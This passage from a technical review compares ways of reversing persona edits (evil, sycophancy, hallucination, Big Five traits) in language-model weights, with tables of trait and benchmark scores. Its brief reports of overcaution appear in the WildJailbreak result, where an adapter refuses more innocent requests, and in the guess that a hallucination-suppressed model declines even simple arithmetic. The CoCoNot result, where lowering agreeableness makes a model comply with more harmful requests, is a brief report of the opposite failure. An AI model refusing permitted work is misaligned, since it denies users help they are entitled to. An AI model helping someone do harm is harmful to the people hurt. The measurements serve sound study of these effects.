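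Part of the difference may come from the size of the subtracted weight change. The one-sided fine-tunes made five passes through their data, whereas the two-sided ones stopped after at most 100 weight updates and used a fifth of the learning rate. Perin and colleagues then multiplied the two-sided deltas by between 4 and 18. Training length, learning rate and coefficient all changed along with the design, so the comparison can't show how much of the extra suppression comes from cancelling shared content.

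The stronger suppression also came with lower scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after adding and after subtracting each delta.

| Model and trait | Unedited | One-sided, added | One-sided, subtracted | Two-sided, added | Two-sided, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 77.10 | 59.97 | 75.89 | 74.45 | 77.18 |
| Llama, hallucination | 77.10 | 76.42 | 75.59 | 36.09 | 0.30 |
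| Llama, sycophancy | 77.10 | 75.97 | 76.72 | 77.41 | 77.63 |
| Qwen, evil | 78.54 | 74.30 | 79.68 | 76.72 | 15.69 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 78.54 | 79.53 | 76.72 | 63.76 | 74.60 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 78.54 | 78.17 | 79.76 | 63.84 | 80.43 |

Subtracting a one-sided delta never lowered the mathematics score by more than 2 points. Subtracting a two-sided delta did little or no harm in four cases and severe harm in two. On Llama, the hallucination delta did serious damage in both directions, as expected from curvature when the step is too large. Splitting the change as before gives an even part of −58.9 points and an odd part of 17.9. For Qwen's evil delta, the two parts are almost equal in size, at −32.3 and 30.5. They nearly cancel when the delta is added, but subtracting it lowers the score by about 63 points. Perin and colleagues couldn't have noticed this when they chose the coefficient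 of 14, because they were testing addition.

The other measures did not show much of the damage. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.26 to 64.21 after the hallucination delta was subtracted, while its coherence fell from 90.74 to 65.15. Qwen kept an MMLU score of 70.94 and a coherence of 86.57 after the edit that cut its mathematics score to 15.69. In *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), which shifts the activations of the same two models, coherence collapsed while MMLU stayed within half a point for nearly every trait.

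A model that solves 0.30% of school math problems may have lost the ability to do arithmetic, but it may also have stopped committing to answers. The trait-suppressing replies for hallucination presumably admit ignorance, and a sixfold step in that direction could produce a model that says it doesn't know even when asked to add two numbers. This would fit the modest fall in MMLU, since the test software normally compares the probabilities of four answer letters and needs no written solution. Perin and colleagues print no math answers from this model, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the low hallucination score reflects excessive caution more than better accuracy.

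### An edit built without fine-tuning

Perin and colleagues' own method turns a steering vector, normally a temporary shift in activations, into a permanent change to the weights. They average a module's output while the model processes trait-inducing replies, then do the same for trait-suppressing replies. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector $s$, and $\bar{s}$ is $s$ scaled to length 1. They also record the module's average input, $\mu$.

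The next step splits the module's weight matrix $W$ by singular value decomposition into input directions $v_i$, each with a strength $\sigma_i$ and an output direction $u_i$. The edit keeps the input directions and strengths but replaces every output direction with $\bar{s}$:

$$E(\bar{s}) = \bar{s}\,q^\top, \qquad q = \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\mu^\top v_i)\,\sigma_i v_i, \qquad W \leftarrow W + \alpha E(\bar{s})$$

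For an input $x$, the edit adds $\alpha(q^\top x)\,\bar{s}$ to the module's output. The output can only move along $\bar{s}$, which is why the edit has rank one. For the average input, the multiplier is

$$q^\top\mu = \sum_i \sigma_i\,|\mu^\top v_i| \geq 0$$

The signs in $q$ ensure that no term is negative, so a positive $\alpha$ pushes toward the trait and a negative one pushes away from it. An input very different from $\mu$ could make $q^\top x$ negative, and subtraction would then push toward the trait.

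Before scaling by the coefficient, the edit is also as large as $W$ (measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries), so a coefficient of 0.05 changes the matrix by 5% of its size. Perin and colleagues used coefficients from 0.03 to 0.05 and edited only the attention modules' output matrices in a band of layers (14 to 19 for sycophancy in Llama).

Their linearity property says that, for the same $W$ and $\mu$,

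$$\beta E(\bar{s}_1) + \gamma E(\bar{s}_2) = E(\beta\bar{s}_1 + \gamma\bar{s}_2)$$

Setting $\beta = -1$ and $\gamma = 0$ gives $-E(\bar{s}) = E(-\bar{s})$. Swapping the trait-inducing and trait-suppressing replies reverses $\bar{s}$, so subtracting the edit for a trait is the same as adding an edit built for its opposite. This equivalence is not guaranteed for fine-tuned deltas. The "opposite" is whatever the model wrote under the suppressing prompts, which for evil may just be ordinary helpful replies. The equivalence also applies only to the weights, not to the model's behaviour. Across traits it is approximate, because Perin and colleagues estimate $\mu$ separately for each trait.

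The method suppressed traits at least as well as the two-sided deltas did, with far less damage. Subtraction lowered the GSM8K score by at most 1 point in five of the six settings and by about 6 points in the sixth, Qwen's hallucination edit.

However, subtracting any one of the trait edits lowered all three scores. On Llama, the hallucination edit lowered evil from 95.42 to 26.22 and sycophancy from 92.06 to 50.57. On Qwen, it lowered evil to 0.02, slightly lower than the evil edit did. The three traits may overlap, since a model that flatters people has to say false things. Alternatively, the edits may weaken the model's obedience to system prompts that assign it a bad character, which all three tests use. A model that ignored such prompts would score low on all three tests without having any of the opposite traits.

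A test with a harmless persona would distinguish between these explanations. Perin and colleagues built an edit for humour that raised Llama's humour score from 0.05 to 79.16. If subtracting that edit also made the model less sycophantic under the sycophancy prompts, weaker obedience to the prompt would be the likelier cause. They don't report trying this.

### Results on other tests

Perin and colleagues also tried the training-free edits on questions unlike those used to build them. For sycophancy, they used three sets of opinion questions, about language-processing research, philosophy and politics. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), which uses the philosophy set, explains that the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that opinion. The table gives the sycophancy scores before and after subtraction.

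| Opinion questions | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 95.25 | 92.09 | 93.40 | 88.01 |
| Philosophy | 91.16 | 88.24 | 98.35 | 96.99 |
| Politics | 83.48 | 75.31 | 80.14 | 80.26 |

Llama's scores fell by 3 to 8 points, compared with 77 points in the main test. Qwen's fell by 5.4 and 1.4 points on two sets and rose by 0.1 on the third. All the scores started above 80, so a floor effect can't explain such small changes. If users' opinions are evenly divided between the two answers, a model that ignored them would match them about half the time, and a contrarian model would match them less often. The edited models score well above both levels.

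The results also cast doubt on Llama's unprompted sycophancy score of 3.60, because the same model sided with the user on most of the opinion questions without being told to flatter. The score measures praise and validation in free-form replies, while the opinion questions measure agreement in a forced choice. An edit built from the first kind of sycophancy evidently has little effect on the second.

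One reason may be that a single direction captures only part of the behaviour. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations under sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions. They kept the sycophantic instruction and shifted the activations along the persona direction by twice the difference between the two conditions. This closed only 21.0% of the gap in sycophancy scores between the two instructions. A second direction, taken from the end of the prompt, closed 54.5%, and the two together closed 74.9%.

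Results for the other two traits were somewhat more encouraging. Subtracting the evil edit raised Llama's score on Moral Stories, a test of moral judgement, from 50.06 to 55.48, and Qwen's from 48.74 to 53.29. Subtracting the hallucination edit raised the share of correct choices on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, from 37.58% to 39.17% on Llama and from 47.98% to 52.75% on Qwen. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so Llama gained 13 correct answers and Qwen 39. The gains are modest, but no prompt was eliciting the trait, so the edits must have done more than cancel a prompt's effect. These results are the paper's best evidence that subtraction can move a model beyond its usual behaviour and toward the opposite trait.

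### What a score near zero can mean

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) prints its full scoring instructions for sycophancy, which define the trait as excessive agreement, praise and validation. Like the malice scale, the sycophancy scale measures only how much of the trait is present. The judge can mark an outright refusal separately, but candour, contrarianism and evasion (such as answering a request for feedback on a business plan by remarking that every business carries risks) could all score close to 0. A low score therefore indicates that the flattery has gone without showing what replaced it.

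Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, shows how easily an edit can suppress agreement in general. Buchan presented Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both sides of 25 topics and steered its activations away from agreement. On topics such as whether cats are better than dogs, the unedited model agreed with whichever side the user took, 93% of the time on average. Steering cut this agreement by 89%, but it also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. A test using only false statements would not have revealed this harm, because the unedited model agreed with fewer than 6% of them.

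Buchan's results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The main prompt cast the model as a friend in a casual conversation. Under a neutral prompt, the unedited model agreed with both sides only 5% of the time, so there was almost no sycophancy to remove, but a weaker version of the same steering still lowered agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. An edit that looks good under a prompt that elicits sycophancy may therefore do mostly harm in ordinary use. Perin and colleagues also measured sycophancy with prompts that elicit it.

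An intervention can make a model agree with users less on matters of opinion while still getting simple facts right. Kelkar and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B toward the roles of a sceptic and a judge, which made it side with users less often on philosophy. They also gave it eight true claims and eight false ones, and an AI reviewer found the correct fact in all 16 replies for both roles. This was a light test, though, because the claims were easy, such as whether water is an element.

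Direct training toward the opposite pole has the same weakness, so it is not necessarily a good benchmark. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO to keep a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason. On a set of fact-checking questions, the model gave in 32.9 points less often. But it also corrected itself 48.9 points less often when it had started with a wrong answer and the user offered real evidence against it. A subtracted model that matched it would have a reversal ratio of 1 on giving in to pressure, even though it would also resist valid corrections.

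They got a better result by training on both situations together. The model then gave in 26.4 points less often and corrected itself 9.7 points more often when the user supplied evidence. The improvement didn't appear for every model and dataset, but it suggests that the training examples have to include candour. Perin and colleagues' one-sided sycophancy delta comes only from sycophantic replies, which contain no examples of a model changing its mind for a good reason.

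Evasion needs to be tested separately. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged correct answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" and recorded whether the model switched to a wrong answer, kept the right one, or withdrew it without offering another. Llama-3.2-1B withdrew its answer 8.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-1.5B only 1.4%, although they switched to a wrong answer about equally often. Perin and colleagues' subtracted models could be tested this way, with true claims and sound corrections mixed in with the false ones.

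## Training the delta on opposed pairs so that it can be reversed

A one-sided delta is trained on examples of only one pole, so it contains little information about the other. Preference training can use examples of both poles in a single fine-tune. The model is trained on two replies to the same prompt, one to favour and one to avoid, and the reply to avoid can come from a character with the opposite trait. Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) trained Big Five adapters this way for *Persona Cartography*. On a test of frustration, reversing one of their adapters had about the same effect as training toward the opposite pole.

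### What a preference pair teaches

The training method is DPO, which Li and colleagues also used for one of their calm models. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a chosen reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$. DPO compares the model being trained with the starting model:

$$u = \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+|x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-|x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y^-|x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta u)$$

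Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $\beta$ is a positive constant. At the start $u$ is 0, because the two models are identical. Training raises $u$ by making the chosen reply more likely, the rejected reply less likely, or both. The first update changes the weights in proportion to

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^+|x) - \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^-|x)$$

Swapping the two replies reverses the sign of this expression. So if one model is trained to prefer warm replies to hostile ones and another is trained to prefer the reverse, their deltas are exactly opposite after one small update. Subtracting either delta then gives the same model as training with the replies swapped. With more updates, the deltas stop being exact opposites because each update starts from weights that earlier updates have changed.

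The model with three possible replies shows why the choice of rejected reply matters. The difference between the log-probabilities of its warm and hostile replies equals the difference between their logits. Training the model to prefer the warm reply to the hostile one therefore raises the warm logit and lowers the hostile logit by equal amounts, however rare the hostile reply is, whereas ordinary training on warm replies hardly changes the hostile logit.

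The table compares three deltas after subtraction, each scaled so that the warm logit falls by 2.

| Training that produced the delta | Warm | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm replies alone | 5.1% | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Warm replies preferred to neutral ones | 4.7% | 94.7% | 0.6% |
| Warm replies preferred to hostile ones | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |

Preference training therefore needs opposed pairs to produce a delta that brings out hostility when subtracted. If the rejected reply is neutral instead, subtracting the delta makes the model neutral and even less hostile than before.

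Many preference datasets do use something like the neutral reply. A stronger model, called the teacher, writes the chosen reply in character, and the model in training supplies the rejected one by answering as it normally would. Let $g_H$ and $g_L$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the teacher's high-trait and low-trait replies, and $g_0$ that of the model's ordinary reply. After one update, training toward each pole gives

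$$\delta_H \propto g_H - g_0, \qquad \delta_L \propto g_L - g_0$$

Both deltas push the model away from its ordinary replies and toward the teacher's writing style, so they have a shared component. Subtracting $\delta_H$ pushes the model back toward its ordinary replies. If the teacher writes both replies, one for each pole, the deltas become

$$\delta_H \propto g_H - g_L, \qquad \delta_L \propto g_L - g_H$$

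The teacher's style is now in both halves of the pair, so it cancels out, as the format does in a two-sided delta. This delta requires one fine-tune instead of two.

### Ten adapters and a control

Baines and colleagues adapted Open Character Training, a published two-stage recipe. They wrote a constitution for each pole of each Big Five trait, stating that the model is like someone at that pole, is unlike someone at the other, and doesn't vary on the remaining four traits. A teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, used these constitutions to write preference pairs for the first stage. In the second stage, the model generates conversations with itself and reflections on its own character, and is then fine-tuned to imitate these transcripts.

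In the original recipe, the rejected reply comes from the model being trained. Baines and colleagues had the teacher write it instead. They found that this gave cleaner trait directions and helped the high-pole adapters (which they call amplifiers) and the low-pole adapters (suppressors) move the trait in opposite directions.

They trained five amplifiers, five suppressors and a control adapter, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the control the same way, using a constitution with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. They repeated the work, with fewer tests, on five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 billion to 32 billion parameters.

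Each of the ten adapters moved its own trait more than the other four. As Baines and colleagues increased an adapter's coefficient, its trait usually moved steadily in the intended direction. With negative coefficients, amplifiers lowered their traits and suppressors raised them. The suppressor result is more notable because Sun and colleagues had subtracted five one-sided low-trait deltas and all five scores had fallen.

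The opposition is also visible in the weights, where every amplifier had a negative cosine similarity with the suppressor for the same trait. Baines and colleagues then looked for the main directions along which the ten adapters differ. Along the first four, the amplifiers and suppressors lay on opposite sides of the starting model. Adapters trained without teacher-written pairs did not show this pattern, as the gradient formulas would predict.

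However, one of the minor directions cleanly separated all ten adapters from the starting model, whichever pole they represented. Baines and colleagues shifted the adapters along this direction, hoping to get purer trait adapters, but the shifted adapters lost their traits. A direction common to all the adapters may therefore help to express each trait, and removing it can do harm.

### Reversed adapters and frustration

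The clearest comparison between subtraction and direct training used Gemma-3-27B. Soligo and colleagues had found that this model becomes increasingly frustrated and desperate when it can't solve a problem. In one reply it begged for help in capital letters and declared the puzzle flawed. Baines and colleagues gave it impossible problems in eight-turn conversations, had a judge model score each reply for frustration, and counted the replies that scored above 5.

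The reversed neuroticism amplifier lowered frustration about as much as the trained suppressor did, and the reversed suppressor raised it about as much as the trained amplifier did. The reversal ratio on this test is therefore close to 1 in both directions.

The rise is stronger evidence of reversal than the fall. Many edits could make a model less frustrated, including one that only made its replies blander. An edit that increases distress must contain something that brings distress out, and this one came from training the model to be calm. Gemma was also frustrated enough at the start for its score to move either way, so the test avoids the floor that limited the malice experiments.

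Frustration is only one part of neuroticism, however. Someone low in neuroticism is also confident and rarely worries about the future, and a test with impossible puzzles doesn't measure that. The result also comes from a single model.

### What the control adapter changed

The control adapter should not have changed the model's personality, but it also affected Gemma's frustration. If its effect represents what all the adapters learned from the training process, and effects scale linearly with the weights, the two ways of lowering neuroticism should produce different levels of frustration. The trained suppressor would include this common effect, while the reversed amplifier would include its opposite. If the common effect raised frustration by 1 point, the trained suppressor would end up 2 points above the reversed amplifier. The two were similar, so either the common effect was small compared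 with the trait effect or it didn't reverse along with the weights.

On one test, the control adapter had almost as large an effect as the agreeableness amplifier. Baines and colleagues measured how often Llama apologises for a correct answer after a user wrongly objects to it, and both adapters changed this rate by similar amounts. Without a control, a researcher would have attributed the amplifier's whole effect to agreeableness. Subtracting the amplifier might also appear to reverse the trait on this test, when most of the change came from removing the effect common to both adapters.

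The control's constitution may itself describe a personality, since a person who never varies on any trait would seem rather flat. Another part of the training could just as well be responsible. Baines and colleagues mention both explanations and don't choose between them.

They found a related asymmetry in a trait they derived from the model's own behaviour. They generated 2,500 conversations with Llama, had a language model answer a 72-item questionnaire at the end of each, and used factor analysis to find groups of correlated answers. One factor was initiative. Its amplifier worked, but its suppressor was weaker and less specific. Both also lowered a second factor, epistemic caution, so training on opposed pairs doesn't guarantee opposite effects on other traits.

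### Less agreeable and more compliant

On CoCoNot, a test of whether models go along with requests they should refuse, Llama complied with harmful requests more often, not less, when Baines and colleagues lowered its agreeableness. Their constitution for agreeableness covers altruism and concern for others as well as trust and compliance, so lowering the trait also reduces concern for people who could be hurt.

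The opposite change, the agreeableness amplifier, also had a drawback. On WildJailbreak, which includes harmful requests in disguise and innocent requests that look harmful, it made the model comply with fewer harmful requests but refuse more innocent ones. Combining it with the conscientiousness amplifier kept harmful compliance low with little increase in mistaken refusals.

Agreeableness affects sycophancy in these models, so a developer might naturally try to reduce sycophancy by subtracting an agreeableness adapter. Even if the subtraction works perfectly, it reverses the whole trait, including the part that makes the model unwilling to help someone do harm.

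### An unpublished study of 134 traits

A second project tried the same kind of training on many more traits. Its main account is *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a draft blog post dated 8 September 2026. No finished version seems to have appeared by October 2026. The draft has not been peer reviewed, and it has gaps for experiments that were still running when the researchers wrote it. The project's records are in the persona-curvature wiki (2026). According to the wiki, Claude compiled it from the project's files, and David Africa, apparently the co-author of *Persona Cartography*, reviewed an earlier write-up. The numbers are best treated as provisional, and the researchers have already corrected some of them.

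They trained 134 adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, one per adjective. A hundred of the adjectives are standard markers for the Big Five, 20 for each trait, such as "kind" and "unkind". The other 34 come from a broader list. For each adjective, a teacher wrote a constitution of 120 to 200 words, then a chosen and a rejected reply to each of 445 prompts. The rejected reply was in the voice of a character at the opposite pole. In an earlier run, *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, the teacher wrote both replies in a single response and could not name the trait in either.

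The training added two small terms to the DPO loss. One rewards the chosen reply directly, at a tenth of the weight of the DPO term, and the other discourages the model from moving far from its starting behaviour. The first has no counterpart for the rejected reply, so it slightly weakens the symmetry between a delta and its reverse.

A control experiment confirms that the contrast within each pair carries the trait. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected replies in half of each adjective's pairs and trained 100 new adapters. The prompts and replies stayed the same, but the two halves now trained the model in opposite directions. The resulting deltas showed no trait structure, and factor analysis found no factors in them.

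### Cosines after preference training and after imitation

After preference training, adapters for adjectives at the same pole of a Big Five trait, such as "kind" and "warm", had an average cosine similarity of +0.245, while adapters for adjectives at opposite poles averaged −0.081. These figures are from the *Stage two* page of the companion site for Personality in weight space.

With a cosine of −0.081, the earlier formula for deltas of equal length implies that the part two opposed deltas have in common still accounts for 46% of each one's squared length. A cosine of −1 is too strict a standard for different adjectives, because even near-synonyms reach only +0.245. If reversing the adapter for "kind" gave a typical adapter for an unkind adjective, the average cosine between opposite poles would be −0.245, about three times the measured value.

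Training on cleaner opposites doesn't bring the adapters much closer to being mirror images. *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)* trained one adapter on each of the ten descriptions from Baines and colleagues' work, in which the two poles of a trait are the same text with the "be like this" and "don't be like this" parts swapped. Ignoring sign, the angle between a trait's two adapters ranged from 65 degrees for extraversion to 83 degrees for neuroticism. On this measure, exact reversals would be 0 degrees apart and unrelated adapters close to 90. The low-pole adapter therefore contains much that the reversed high-pole adapter lacks.

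These cosines also depend on the random numbers that fill a LoRA adapter's matrix $A$ at the start of training. All 134 adapters started with the same numbers. When the researchers retrained 40 adjectives from different random numbers, each new adapter was still closest to the original for its own adjective, but the average cosine between the two was only 0.018. A cosine near zero between two poles is therefore not very informative unless both adapters started from the same numbers.

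In the second stage of training, each model generated 12,000 transcripts of itself in character, and a new adapter learned to imitate them. This raised the average cosine between adapters for opposite poles to +0.123 and lowered the average between those for adjectives at the same pole to +0.191. An adapter for kindness was then almost as similar to one for unkindness as to another for kindness. The deltas that Sun and colleagues made by ordinary fine-tuning were also positively correlated with one another.

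The researchers traced much of the similarity to one direction, which accounts for 15% of the squared length of the average imitation adapter. They added and subtracted this direction by itself, with these results:

| Measure | Subtracted (−4) | Unedited | Added (+4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person words per 1,000 | 21.8 | 36.1 | 47.2 |
| Second-person words per 1,000 | 34.0 | 22.8 | 12.3 |
| Replies with markdown formatting | 100% | 96% | 46% |
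| Replies in character | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Adding the direction turned formatted advice into first-person speech from inside the situation. Subtracting it produced more advice addressed to "you", in a narrower vocabulary. These steps were about five times as large as the amount of the direction in a finished adapter. The result still supports one possible explanation for the "As an AI" disclaimers in Sun and colleagues' interviews, that subtracting any persona training also subtracts the habit of speaking as a person.

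The direction depends little on any particular personality. The researchers repeated the imitation stage five times with a constitution for a helpful assistant that has no distinctive character. The five adapters reached 78% of the trait adapters' average cosine with the shared direction. They also resembled the adapter for "unemotional" more than any other, which fits the suspicion that Baines and colleagues' control adapter had a personality.

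Baines and colleagues' adapters reverse well even though they also went through an imitation stage. In the 134-adjective project, a finished adapter consists of the preference adapter plus a quarter of the imitation adapter, and each contributes half of its squared length. Yet the pattern of similarities among the finished adapters correlates at 0.99 with the pattern after preference training alone. At normal strength, the shared direction also had little effect on the traits. For 15 adjectives, the intended trait moved by 22.3 points with preference training alone, 24.5 with preference training plus slightly more of the shared direction than a finished adapter contains, and 30.3 with the finished adapter. Reversing the shared direction along with the rest of the adapter would probably change the style of the replies more than the trait scores.

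### Equal steps with unequal results

The researchers then tested whether moving the weights by the same distance in opposite directions changes behaviour by the same amount. They ran a factor analysis on the 134 deltas and found five factors, which roughly match the Big Five. Each factor gives a direction in the weights that combines many adapters. They added and subtracted each direction and collected answers to 24 open-ended prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 7 without being told which model wrote them.

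The draft describes a step of 2 as two adapter lengths, but Personality in weight space's *Behaviour* corrects this to one. The odd and even parts in the table are calculated from the draft's scores in the same way as before.

| Direction | Matching trait | Change at −2 | Change at +2 | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Agreeableness | −2.1 | +1.5 | 1.80 | −0.30 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | −3.5 | +0.7 | 2.10 | −1.40 |
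| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability | −1.9 | +0.2 | 1.05 | −0.85 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | −0.6 | +1.5 | 1.05 | +0.45 |
| Imagination | Intellect | −2.1 | +1.1 | 1.60 | −0.50 |

(Intellect is the project's name for openness. The third direction runs toward courage and away from fear, in spite of its name, so a positive step should raise emotional stability.)

All ten changes have the right sign, and the odd part is larger than the even part in every row. In Sun and colleagues' subtraction results, by contrast, the fall common to both poles was larger than the part due to the trait for all five traits. Directions built from both poles therefore reversed much more reliably than one-sided deltas, but the comparison is only suggestive because the studies differ in many other ways.

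The changes in the two directions are still far from equal. Competence fell five times as far as it rose, partly because the unedited model already scored about 5.7 for conscientiousness, which left less room to rise than to fall. Limited room doesn't explain the result for arousal, which could have moved roughly 3 points either way but rose two and a half times as far as it fell. It doesn't explain the third row either, where emotional stability rose by only 0.2 although it could have risen by more than 2 points.

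The coefficients that combine the 134 adapters into each direction add up to zero, so anything all the adapters share equally cancels out. This rules out a simple shared component as the cause of the asymmetry. The remaining explanation is how behaviour responds to the weights, which need not be symmetrical even if the direction is perfectly two-sided.

Another problem with the fearful-withdrawal direction is that it isn't specific to emotional stability. Its effect on that trait was only 1.08 times its average effect on the other four, while the warmth direction's effect on agreeableness was ten times its average effect on the other traits.

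### Subtracting an axis compared with training the low pole

The project also has the data to compare subtraction with direct training. *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026) builds an axis for each Big Five trait by averaging the adapters for its high-pole adjectives and subtracting the average for its low-pole ones. It compares the results with those of the ten dedicated adapters trained on Baines and colleagues' descriptions. Each score is the change as a percentage of the largest change possible in that direction, and the last column divides the effect of subtracting the axis by the effect of training toward the low pole.

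| Trait | Axis added | Trained toward high pole | Axis subtracted | Trained toward low pole | Reversal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +50 | +64 | −26 | −21 | 1.2 |
| Agreeableness | +71 | +60 | −54 | −36 | 1.5 |
| Conscientiousness | +58 | +35 | −73 | −48 | 1.5 |
| Emotional stability | +25 | +10 | −57 | −26 | 2.2 |
| Intellect | +74 | +68 | −50 | −23 | 2.2 |

Every ratio is above 1, but this doesn't show that subtraction is the better method. The axis averages 20 adapters, so the quirks of individual adjectives largely cancel and nearly the whole step changes the trait. A dedicated adapter of similar length points only partly along the axis, with absolute cosines of 0.2 to 0.6 for the low-pole adapters. A fairer comparison would use a smaller step along the axis, which would presumably bring most of the ratios closer to 1.

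The axis is also two-sided, so half of the subtraction comes from training directly toward the low pole. Unlike the Gemma experiment, the project's steering experiments all reverse such combinations, so they don't show what happens when one reverses a single trained amplifier.

The side effects are further evidence of curvature. Adding the agreeableness axis lowered conscientiousness by 20% of the available room and intellect by 24%. Subtracting it lowered them by 29% and 14%. If behaviour were linear, one of the two steps should have raised both scores. Subtracting the extraversion axis lowered intellect more than it lowered extraversion.

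A poor adapter can be the reason a trait fails to rise, even when the model already scores high on it. The ten adapters for high-conscientiousness adjectives did not raise conscientiousness on average, and the researchers first attributed this to a ceiling effect because the model's starting score was high. The dedicated adapter then raised the score by 35% of the available room on the same prompts.

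### Questionnaires that miss the trait

The judge scored the models' answers to ordinary questions. The researchers also had the adapted models fill in the 44-item Big Five Inventory, with much poorer results. The unedited model agreed with almost everything. It gave an average rating of 4.64 out of 5 to items where agreement means more of the trait and 2.88 to items where agreement means less, although a consistent respondent who rates the first kind high should rate the second kind low.

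As a result, the questionnaire hardly distinguished adapters for opposite poles. On a scale from 0 to 1, adapters for high-agreeableness adjectives averaged 0.918 for agreeableness and those for low-agreeableness adjectives 0.942, which is a tiny difference in the wrong direction. Only extraversion showed a difference that chance would rarely produce. (*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* counts two traits out of five, but the table on Personality in weight space supports only one at the usual threshold.)

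Self-ratings also agreed poorly with the judge. Across the 100 marker adjectives, the correlation was 0.40 for extraversion, 0.32 for conscientiousness, 0.04 for openness and −0.15 for agreeableness. For neuroticism, the tendency to agree with items predicted the questionnaire score at 0.72, so an edit that made the model slightly less likely to agree with items could look like a change in neuroticism.

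TRAIT, a longer questionnaire with 1,600 multiple-choice items based on specific situations, worked better. It separated high-pole from low-pole adapters in the right direction for all five traits, and its agreeableness score correlated at 0.82 with an adapter's position along the warmth direction. Baines and colleagues also used TRAIT, alongside judged replies. If they had relied on a short self-rating inventory, they might have concluded that their adapters had no effect, whether applied normally or in reverse.

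### Why this doesn't show that one-sided deltas reverse

The neuroticism amplifier that worked in reverse on Gemma was trained on calm replies as well as anxious ones. Every pair in its first stage contained a low-neuroticism reply, which training made less likely and subtraction made more likely. The result shows that an adapter can store both ends of a trait and that changing its sign can bring out either one, but not that training on anxious replies alone would have stored the calm end.

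The limited evidence points the other way. Baines and colleagues got less opposition between amplifiers and suppressors when the rejected replies came from the model itself, and in the 134-adjective project, opposite poles had a positive cosine after imitation training. But neither comparison isolates the cause. When Baines and colleagues replaced the model's own replies with the teacher's, they changed both the trait in the rejected reply and its author, and a mismatch in writing style could account for some of the difference. In the 134-adjective project, the imitation stage used self-generated transcripts and the preference stage did not.

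A proper test would train three adapters with the same prompts and teacher, varying only the rejected replies. The first would be trained on the teacher's anxious replies alone. The second would be trained on the same replies paired with neutral ones from the same teacher as the rejected alternative, and the third would use calm ones instead. Reversing all three and comparing them with a model trained directly to be calm would show how much the reversal depends on having calm examples. If the second adapter reversed as well as the third, the contrast between anxious and calm would matter less than the style that the paired replies share.

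As with a two-sided delta, anyone who has the examples can also train the opposite trait directly, here by swapping the chosen and rejected replies. Training took about ten minutes on one A100 GPU for each of the ten Big Five factor adapters in *Persona Cartography*. A reversible adapter is still useful because it lets a developer strengthen, weaken or reverse the trait without retraining.

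## Step size and measurement: telling an opposite trait from a weakened or broken model

Subtracting the same weight change can slightly weaken the trait or make the model useless, depending on the coefficient that scales it. Researchers therefore try a range of coefficients and look for one that changes the trait while leaving other abilities mostly intact. Whether the result counts as an opposite trait also depends on how they measure behaviour. A personality questionnaire is the easiest measure to use, but it is a poor guide to how the model behaves.

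### Choosing the coefficient

Experimenters usually run a sweep, subtracting the delta at perhaps ten or twenty strengths and testing each resulting model on the trait and on a control task that the edit should not affect. A common rule is to accept the largest step at which the model keeps at least 95% of its original control score. If the starting model solves 80% of a set of mathematics problems, the edited model must solve at least 76%. Ilharco and colleagues used a similar rule for GPT-2, but with a fixed allowance instead of a percentage, letting perplexity rise by at most 0.5.

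The sweep and the final test need different questions, because a coefficient that looks best on one set of questions partly fits the quirks of that set. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, though it steers activations instead of editing weights. The study covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination in three small chat models, with ten questions per trait to choose a strength and ten others to test it. The chosen strength was the one with the highest trait score among those that kept average coherence at 75 out of 100 or above. On the test questions, coherence stayed above that limit in only six of the nine cases.

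They also found that the same strength has different effects on different traits. To reach a trait score of 60 in Qwen3-8B, their method needed a strength of 1.22 for evil, 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for hallucination. If weight changes behave similarly, comparing traits at one fixed coefficient, like the −1 that Sun and colleagues used throughout, can make a trait seem not to reverse when the step was just too small for it.

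Jin and colleagues convert a requested score into a strength by fitting a curve that can only rise. This is risky for subtraction because such a curve would hide a change in direction. For example, Sun and colleagues' low-agreeableness delta may have raised agreeableness slightly at small steps before lowering it at −1. A sweep for subtraction should include small steps and plot the raw scores.

### How losses grow with the step

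Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, tested step sizes well past the useful range. They used six models that match images to text and eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs. They recorded how fine-tuning one model on a task changed the similarity it assigns to each pairing of an image with a class name, then edited a different model so that its similarities changed by the opposite amount. They thus reversed the recorded change in outputs rather than the weight change itself. This record can also be used with a model of a different design.

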